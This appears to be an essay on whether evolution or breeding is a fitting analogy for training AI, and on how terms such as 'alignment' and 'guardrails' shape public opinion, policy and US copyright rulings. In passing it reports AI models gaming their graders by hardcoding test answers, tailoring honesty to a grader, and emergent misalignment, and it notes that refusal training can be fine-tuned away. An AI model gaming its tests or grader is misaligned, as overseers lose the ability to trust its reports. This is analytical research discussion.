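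In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that humans don't aim at genetic fitness. He thinks this should be uncontroversial, since hardly anyone would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes. The second, which he accepts needs more argument, is that the future would be bad if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about genetic fitness.

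A separate argument is that AI systems themselves might compete and spread like organisms, and so be subject to natural selection. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine this argument in *The Selfish Machine*. The argument is about which systems people keep and copy, so it does not depend on how gradient descent works.

### One training run or two

The argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that this mapping is wrong because a human brain learns throughout life from rewards and prediction errors. Someone who grew up on the savanna and someone who grew up in Chicago are therefore two training runs with similar starting points and different data, rather than one brain trained on the savanna and deployed in Chicago.

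In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that natural selection couldn't penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalize behavior they don't want. He thinks learning within a lifetime is a better model for training than evolution is. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs the learning algorithm that a brain then runs. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the engineers who choose a network's architecture and training method, and gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime.

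Pope is right that a model with fixed weights is unlike a child who grows up with ice cream, but part of the problem remains. Evolution supplied the brain's reward signals, and in a world with ice cream and contraception those signals no longer reliably lead people to what selection favored. A developer who kept using an old reward function in a new environment could have the same problem.

Pope also disputes the sharp left turn. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while the gene pool changes once. For most animals, death wipes out nearly everything learned. Human culture saves some of it. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He concludes that humans took off because nearly all of this learning had previously been lost, and that AI developers don't discard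 learning this way.

Byrnes replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that people don't just pass on ideas, but also judge which ones make sense and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating new options for itself, and its trained aims would have to survive each change.

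Even so, Byrnes doesn't think evolution is a great analogy. He replaces it with a story about a designer named Ev, who writes the human genome much as an engineer writes training code and then leaves the brains to learn without supervision. A commenter on Byrnes's review pointed out a difference between the two cases. Ev could specify only some crude desires, such as for food and comfort, whereas language models train on a vast record of what people value.

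### Whether selection has a target

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, disputed the first premise in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not itself the thing selected for. Suppose a breeder who likes light-colored moths has 36 light ones, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, and color depends on a single gene. The breeder breeds from all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light variant rises from 60% to 67.5% of the gene's copies, and on average each light copy leaves about 1.4 times as many copies as a dark one. The light variant is therefore fitter, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than for lightness.

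The traits that natural selection favors also change. Soot from English factories favored dark moths, and cleaner air later favored light ones. Sotala concludes that evolution never trained humans on one fixed objective. Selection gave them desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children, and most people still act on all three. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, by killing or neglecting infants.

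A commenter who defended the analogy answered that a breeder makes moths of a certain color fitter by picking that color, whereas in the wild a color spreads because moths that have it survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore explain both changes in color. This seems right, so the first premise still works as a reasonable shorthand. Soares grants that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might likewise conclude that humans have no goals coherent enough to respect.

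Jacob Cannell accepts fitness as the criterion and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by something like the number of gene copies, and by that measure a species with more than 8 billion members has done extremely well. The same history counts as a failure if we judge it by people's motives. Soares would reply that the count reflects the options people have had so far; most parents would still love their children if the children could somehow do without genomes.

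### What one case can establish

Sotala later distinguished a weak version of the argument, that a trained aim won't automatically persist when circumstances change, from a strong one, that behavior will probably depart from the aim beyond recognition. He accepted the weak version, and the commenter replied that this was enough for the argument.

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents both sides of this debate as a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir says humans disprove the expectation that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. Simplicia agrees that the expectation is silly and says she never held it, but she thinks developers can learn to predict which training setups produce which aims.

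One counterexample is enough to refute an alignment plan that assumes a model will want whatever its training rewarded, as even some of the analogy's harshest critics concede. But a single case can't show how often this failure happens, especially when evolution and training differ so much. Of the three uses of an analogy, the comparison with evolution is useful for suggesting a hypothesis but provides little evidence for it.

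The philosopher William MacAskill criticized the book's analogy on the grounds that developers can test a model in many environments, inspect its internal states and train against a desire for power. A defender replied that the analogy supports only the first step of the argument, which is that the link between training and preferences is complicated. The book then adds that some problems will stay hidden until late and will be hard to fix. This reading is fair, but it means the title's prediction depends heavily on premises that human evolution can't establish.

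### The size of the genome

Natural selection and gradient descent are close relatives mathematically. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. In the form that the geneticist Russell Lande published in 1979, with gradient descent beside it for comparison, this is

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \log \bar W \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L$$

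Here z̄ is the list of a population's average traits, W̄ is its average fitness, and *G* describes its heritable variation. On the right, θ is the weights, η the step size and *L* the loss. The analogy is formal. A population follows its gradient through births and deaths and can't respond where *G* is zero, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope for every weight directly.

The amounts of information also differ greatly. A human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, that our ancestors could gain only a handful of bits per generation from natural selection.

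In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had treated appealing to this bottleneck as a rationalization for ignoring the warning. The supplement calls it the most important known difference between evolution and gradient descent, and uses it as a further reason for pessimism. It argues that a small genome could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so it was simpler to build people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can produce honest-sounding talk in an AI that doesn't care about honesty. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar point about empathy. Human brains could reuse their own machinery to model other people, but an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain.

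The same difference gives critics hope. No genome could have specified "inclusive genetic fitness" as a goal, because nobody had the concept until the twentieth century. A language model learns about human welfare from text before alignment training begins, so alignment training has a concept to work with. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people say. They are right that understanding a value is different from holding it, but the critics are also right that developers don't face the obstacle that limited natural selection.

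These arguments are now claims about what gradient descent tends to find, and they no longer depend on an analogy with evolution. Researchers can test them without resolving questions about human evolution.

### Dogs, hens and beetles

Some critics of the 2025 book prefer to compare training with selective breeding. Breeders choose their animals' surroundings and which traits to keep, much as developers choose the data and the grader. People bred dogs to behave well around people, not to spread their genes in every possible environment, and most breeds rarely attack without provocation. The change is physical as well as behavioral, since dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

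The pessimist in Davis's dialogue offers two counterexamples. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat one another's larvae rather than to have fewer young. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay less. Simplicia replies that these breeders had not thought carefully about what they were selecting for. Developers have the same problem when they reward a model for passing tests and it learns to hardcode the answers.

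Training also has advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to turn up, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight. Simplicia doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English. Defenders of the evolution argument object that the dog comparison leaves out the final change in circumstances, because a dog has never had the chance to run the world. They add that nobody can realistically test what a person would do as emperor of the galaxy. One admirer of the dog comparison also worries that superintelligent dogs might replace us with better owners.

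| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Selective breeding | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies in a population | Connections in one brain | Gene frequencies in a breeding stock | The weights of one model |
| Information per step | A few bits per generation | Hard to measure, but a brain may update several times a second | A few bits per generation | A slope for every weight, though a right-or-wrong reward adds at most one bit per answer |
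| Who chooses the criterion | Nobody | Evolution fixed the basic rewards; parents and teachers choose some of the lessons | The breeder | The developer |
| What it suggests about new situations | Aims part from the criterion when new options appear | Aims depend on upbringing and keep changing with experience | The chosen trait mostly holds in familiar surroundings, sometimes by an unwelcome route | ? |

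The choice of analogy largely determines what people predict about a trained model. Someone who starts from evolution and the human use of contraception will expect a model's aims to diverge from its training, while someone who starts from the breeding of spaniels will expect them to stay aligned with it. No analogy matches training in every respect. Lifetime learning is closest in what changes, and breeding is closest in who chooses the criterion. The match also varies with the stage of training. Pretraining is very different from natural selection because it corrects the model at every token, but giving a single right-or-wrong reward for a long answer is somewhat more like survival or death.

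Under Bartha's requirements, the disagreement turns on why human aims diverged from fitness. One explanation is that a genome could not encode the concept of fitness, which doesn't carry over to language models. Another is that selection judges only behavior, and many different motives produce the same behavior, which does carry over. Both explanations are plausible and may be partly true, and nobody can rerun human evolution to find out how much each contributed.

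### Should anyone argue this way?

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people should largely stop relying on analogies about AI risk. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had mentioned people who raise a baby chimpanzee that may one day tear off their faces, and Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. Either animal can show that an outcome is possible, but he said that showing it is likely would require collecting all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones.

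The computer scientist Boaz Barak is less strict in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023). He uses metaphors in teaching and research as "intuition pumps", but distrusts articles that conclude something about AI because it is "just like" something else. He would accept the narrower claim that one aspect of AI resembles one aspect of something else. His favorite comparison is between deep learning and human learning. Lifetime learning looks like the closest match to training, but it also has an awkward result. It suggests that models should benefit greatly from a curriculum that goes from easy material to hard, and Barak had yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do.

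Defenders answer that people who claim to extrapolate from current trends also rely on intuition, but less openly. One of Barnett's commenters suggested always offering two rival analogies and explaining which fits better, so that readers can at least see that the writer chose one over another.

Others defend analogies as a way to find hypotheses. A skeptic complained that evolution doesn't help predict how a training algorithm works, or even distinguish Adam from AdamW, two common versions of gradient descent. A commenter replying to the question *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* listed parallels between the two fields. For example, evolutionary arms races are common, and people who craft inputs to fool a neural network can usually beat the people defending it. The list shows that the analogy can organize known results, but a prediction made before an experiment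 would be better evidence that it is useful.

### What measurements of models add

In 2022, Yudkowsky could call humans the only case of its kind, but researchers can now check some of the argument's steps on language models. Training on reward made one o3 checkpoint's honesty depend on what it believed its grader wanted. The emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code supports the claim that training can produce more than developers asked for. But none of the three sources would have led anyone to expect that result, since people don't usually turn malicious after learning one bad work habit.

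Other measurements support the optimists. Davis's Simplicia cites a network that researchers trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. When they examined its internal workings, they found an algorithm for modular addition, so in this case the network learned what it was trained to do. Doomimir objects that this result depends on the training data, the test and the optimizer, and that human values are a much harder target. But researchers can vary the data and the optimizer and see what changes, which nobody can do with human evolution.

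Byrnes doubts that such experiments can settle the main question. In early 2025 he wrote that available models could not yet keep making discoveries and building on them, so nobody had observed the change he worries about. He noted then that AI systems had not proved long-open conjectures on their own. They have since proved some, but his standard also requires a system to revise its lasting knowledge without people retraining it. The commenter who disagreed with him expects progress in small steps, so that developers can use each new model to find out what their training missed. That would work only if a model's options don't expand much between tests.

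## What the public, courts and policymakers take from these words

Researchers who disagree about whether training resembles evolution can go back to the equations, but a newspaper reader who learns that a company has "aligned" its chatbot has only the word to judge by. Critics say that such words mislead the public and benefit the people who use them. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether readers are misled.

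### One word, two meanings

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) makes this complaint in the most detail. Most words have several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when speakers gain from it, for example by impressing the public with a broad meaning while keeping a narrow definition ready for critics.

To the public and policymakers, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between an AI system and human values. In technical work, it usually means something much narrower, such as training against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. A company that uses the word can therefore seem to promise good values when it has committed only to a procedure or a benchmark score.

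They add that programmers used to call unintended behavior a bug, a defect in a product, whereas "misalignment" suggests a conflict between human and machine values. This is a fair point about blame, but the newer word also reflects a real change. A programmer can usually find and rewrite the code that causes a bug, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights.

LaCroix and colleagues' clearest case is "chain of thought", the name for text that a model writes before its final answer. Both meanings appear in the paper that popularized the term. Its title says that the technique "Elicits Reasoning", but the text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". For "alignment", LaCroix and colleagues describe what the ambiguity allows developers to do, but they don't document a developer who made the broad promise and then retreated from it.

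The term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", describes this practice. Under its definition, a speaker doesn't have to intend any deception, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable. Many readers will still hear an accusation of deliberate manipulation, so the word itself has the fault it describes.

LaCroix and colleagues accept some scientific metaphors, such as those in the long exchange between reinforcement learning and research on dopamine, where "reward" helped both fields without anyone confusing brains with programs. They think the audience has changed, since until the 1990s such language circulated mainly among experts who knew its limits. That seems too generous to the experts, since McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers were fooling themselves.

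Their evidence consists mostly of papers, advertisements and headlines. It shows that the words are ambiguous and that companies and journalists like them, but it doesn't show what readers conclude.

### How a comparison can reach policy

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, collected 55 analogies for AI in the institute's *AI is Like…*, including "alien", "slave" and "the new electricity". Few of them concern training. The list includes "evolutionary process", which Maas notes draws attention to unpredictable results and reward hacking. It does not include dopamine, inoculation, energy landscapes or quantum collapse.

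He describes five stages at which a comparison can influence what a society does about a technology.

| Stage | One of Maas's examples |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Calling an electric car a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested during a slump |
| Research on a technology's effects | Comparing software code with legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study code |
| Setting the agenda | Stressing gruesome injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but worked less well against "killer robots" |
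| Policymaking | Treating AI systems as "products" points to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development |
| Legislation and court rulings | US law may shield chatbot companies from liability for false statements if courts compare chatbots to search engines, but not if courts treat them as creators of content |

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* highlights another of Maas's cases, in which the US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. Maas contends that this helped justify creating US Cyber Command. It may have, but the military had reasons to defend its computer networks whatever it called them. Histories like this show that a word and a decision went together, but rarely what would have happened with a different word. Even a phrase as vivid as "killer robots" had less effect than campaigners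 hoped.

Maas also describes a "battle of analogies" over image generators. Artists suing the companies called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders compared a program to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. In a 2025 case about books, the judge assumed that the language models contained compressed copies and still ruled that training them was lawful. That ruling therefore did not depend on whether a model contains other people's work, as a collage does, or only measurements of it.

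### An experiment on human-like wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording changes people's views. Between January and May 2026 they recruited US residents whose main language was English. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered more questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading-comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

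The articles were about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Hou and colleagues edited each set into two versions with the same content. In the articles about language models, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them".

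The questions fell into five groups:

1. Who is responsible when AI causes harm: the user, the developer or the AI system itself?
2. Could humans lose control of AI?
3. Will AI equal or replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers?
4. How far can safety testing prevent harm?
5. Is AI good or bad for society overall?

For each outcome, the researchers compared how much the two groups of readers changed:

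$$\text{effect} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{human-like}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{neutral}}$$

If agreement that humans might lose control rose by 0.3 points among readers of the human-like version and by 0.2 points among other readers, the effect of the wording would be the difference, 0.1 points.

They judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favor of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of a plausible size. An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect. The table shows how many of the 13 outcomes fell into each category.

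| | Both technologies combined | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for no effect | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Evidence for an effect | 0 | 1 (weak) | 0 |

The one weak effect concerned whether AI will match human teachers. Participants also described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Those who had read articles describing language models in human-like terms did not use more human-like language than the other readers.

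To check whether half an hour of reading could change people's minds at all, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37).

The check worked only for those two outcomes. Even the warning articles produced no clear change in people's views on losing control of AI, so a null result on that question is less informative. People also answered different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which could account for some of the drop in confidence. This does not affect the main comparison, because both groups answered the same questions.

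These results are good evidence that reading neutral phrases instead of human-like ones in a single sitting has little or no effect on people's general opinions about AI. They don't rule out small effects, or effects that build up over years of headlines. Both versions kept the phrase "deep learning", so even the neutral version contained some human-like language.

It also did not test metaphors from physics or biology, such as comparing a model's reward to dopamine or a training method to a vaccine. And it measured opinions, whereas a scientific metaphor is more likely to affect specific inferences. Gentner and Gentner found an effect of that kind when they asked students what happens to the current when a second resistor is added. Researchers could run a comparable test for alignment by describing inoculation prompting to people with or without the medical name, then asking them whether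 the model would still show the unwanted trait if someone asked for it.

Other experiments give mixed results. A 2024 study by Nanna Inie and colleagues found no overall effect of human-like descriptions on trust in AI products. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument changed how people divided blame between the system and its creators. This need not conflict with Hou and colleagues' study, because its evidence on how much people blame the AI system itself was inconclusive for the articles on language models.

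### Metaphors people choose and metaphors they are given

People also come up with their own metaphors. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed around 1,000 new people a month, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted the answers into 20 groups. The most common were tools and brains, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. About 4% of people compared AI to a child and 2% to an animal. One person wrote that AI works like teaching a dog tricks, where you show it what to do and reward it for doing well. This describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning quite well, except that the model doesn't receive its reward the way a dog receives a treat.

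People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and survey date explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding which of the 20 metaphors people chose raised this to 15%, and adding scores for each metaphor's warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%.

Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish causation. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of research, therefore goes too far when it treats the findings as evidence of how metaphors can manipulate trust. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, but millions of people were also getting used to chatbots that talk like people, and this may have influenced them more than anything they read about AI.

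Different human-like qualities may also affect trust differently. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. If that holds more widely, "reasoning" could lead people to trust AI too much and "dopamine" could lead them to trust it too little.

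The usual evidence that metaphors can change policy views comes from experiments on crime that the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011. Participants read a short report about rising crime in a city, which described crime either as a "beast" preying on the city or as a "virus" infecting it. Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement. Cheng and colleagues write that the virus version led people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. Maas is more careful, noting that most people in both groups favored law enforcement, though the majority was smaller in the virus group.

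In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues disputed even that, reporting four experiments in which the metaphor had no effect. They added a version without either metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's views before the reading as well as after. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement whichever version they read, much as Hou and colleagues found that content mattered more than wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. The effect may well be real under some conditions, but it is too fragile to support confident claims about how the words "reward" and "alignment" affect public opinion.

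### Schoolchildren in copyright court

Judges have to give reasons, so their rulings show how a comparison contributed to a decision more clearly than surveys do. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether training a language model is like teaching a child.

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, including the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the copying of their books to train the models behind Claude. They argued, among other things, that the models would produce an explosion of competing works. Judge William Alsup answered in his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". He ruled that the training was fair use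 but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not.

The authors had made a similar comparison themselves, arguing that training a model on books was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that authors should be able to forbid such training. Alsup accepted the comparison but reached the opposite conclusion, because it would be "unthinkable" to charge readers each time they remembered a book or drew on it in their own writing.

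Two days later, Judge Vincent Chhabria of the same court called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" creating a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

The judges disagreed mainly about why copyright law allows teaching schoolchildren to write, rather than about the facts. In Bartha's terms, this reason is the connection within the source. For Alsup, the reason is that the law does not protect authors from competition by new, original works. If so, the number of new works makes no difference, and the comparison holds. For Chhabria, the law exists to preserve the incentive to write, which a flood of machine-written books could destroy. Scale is then an essential difference,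 and the comparison fails. As Norton would expect, each ruling rests on a legal principle, and a judge who was sure of that principle could reach the same result without the comparison.

The disagreement also didn't change who won on training. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing the company presented no meaningful evidence that its models would dilute the market for their books.

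Neither ruling was about alignment training. Alsup described training as finding statistical relationships among fragments of text, which is pretraining, and wrote that further steps in refining the model were "not at issue here". The comparison to a pupil learning to write arguably fits those later steps better, because a teacher marks the pupil's work much as a grader scores the model's.

### What happened to the comparison afterward

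Each side of the copyright debate drew on the ruling it preferred. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* called the schoolchildren analogy "absurd", given AI's speed and scale. The Authors Guild said that AI companies often compare training to teaching people and welcomed Chhabria's rejection of that comparison. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) was more skeptical of Chhabria and argued that AI has so far tended to enhance human creative work rather than replace it.

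On June 27, Chhabria also dismissed the authors' remaining claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, partly because he had already found Meta's copying to be fair use (Sookman, 2025, *meta copyright ai success in recent legal battles*).

In the Anthropic case, a different comparison with a human reader worked against the company. At a hearing, its lawyer suggested that to judge someone who downloads a book to review it, one could ask whether the person kept the copy afterward or also read it for pleasure. Alsup applied the same question to Anthropic, which had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup (2025) quoted the lawyer's suggestion again when he denied the company's request to pause the case that August. This comparison was more useful than the one with schoolchildren because it led to a question that could be answered from the evidence.

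Anthropic soon agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, so no appeals court ruled on the schoolchildren comparison in that case. Lawyers have since concentrated on evidence. In the practitioners' guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, Barceló (2026) advises plaintiff authors to collect evidence of market harm, especially from works that compete indirectly with theirs.

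### How official texts describe training

The two orders also show how officials describe the technology when they aren't arguing by analogy. Chhabria covers alignment training in one sentence, writing that developers may "post-train" or "finetune" a model to improve it at particular tasks or adjust its outputs, for example to prevent offensive statements. This describes the purpose accurately without an analogy. "Prevent" is a little strong, since later fine-tuning can bring such statements back. The sentence also leaves out graders, so a reader would not learn that someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

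Chhabria adds that a model's training data limits what it can produce. An image generator whose only example of a bridge was the Golden Gate would probably draw any bridge as an orange-red suspension bridge. The example works well for pretraining but less well for reinforcement learning, where a grader's scores add information that was not in the original training data.

He also says that books are good for training a model's "memory", and explains in the next sentence that the technical term is "context window", the amount of text a model can take in at once. Without that explanation, most readers would take "memory" to mean what a model retains from one conversation to the next. His one-line explanation avoids the ambiguity that LaCroix and colleagues complain about.

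Alsup's order describes training well in literal terms but also uses a misleading comparison. He writes that Anthropic's models, "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", trained on books to create something different, not to replicate them. That may describe what Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't describe the calculation, because the pretraining loss on a book is lowest when the model predicts every word of it exactly. Alsup himself assumes that the models had memorized books almost word for word, and that separate software kept the copied text from reaching users.

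Metaphors in policy documents tend to be blander. The blog Making Science Public cites research that found mostly stock metaphors in the EU's AI Act, such as journeys and tools. UNESCO's guidance on AI in education is more figurative, describing AI systems that "ingest" data, reason and act as coaches or advisors. Those findings concern AI in general rather than alignment training, and the blogger knew of no academic study of the metaphors in "alignment" or "guardrails". LaCroix and colleagues' discussion of "alignment" partly fills that gap.

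Companies and officials both use "guardrails" for safety measures, so the word may deserve more attention. The blog quotes Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails would help on a dangerous path, or whether we should take a different one.

The word also covers two different things. One is a separate program that checks what goes into a model and what comes out, like the software in Alsup's case. This is at least a barrier outside the model, as a guardrail is outside the car. The other is a trained tendency to refuse, which comes from the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior and is more like a driver's habit of staying in lane. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the program and remove the tendency by fine-tuning.
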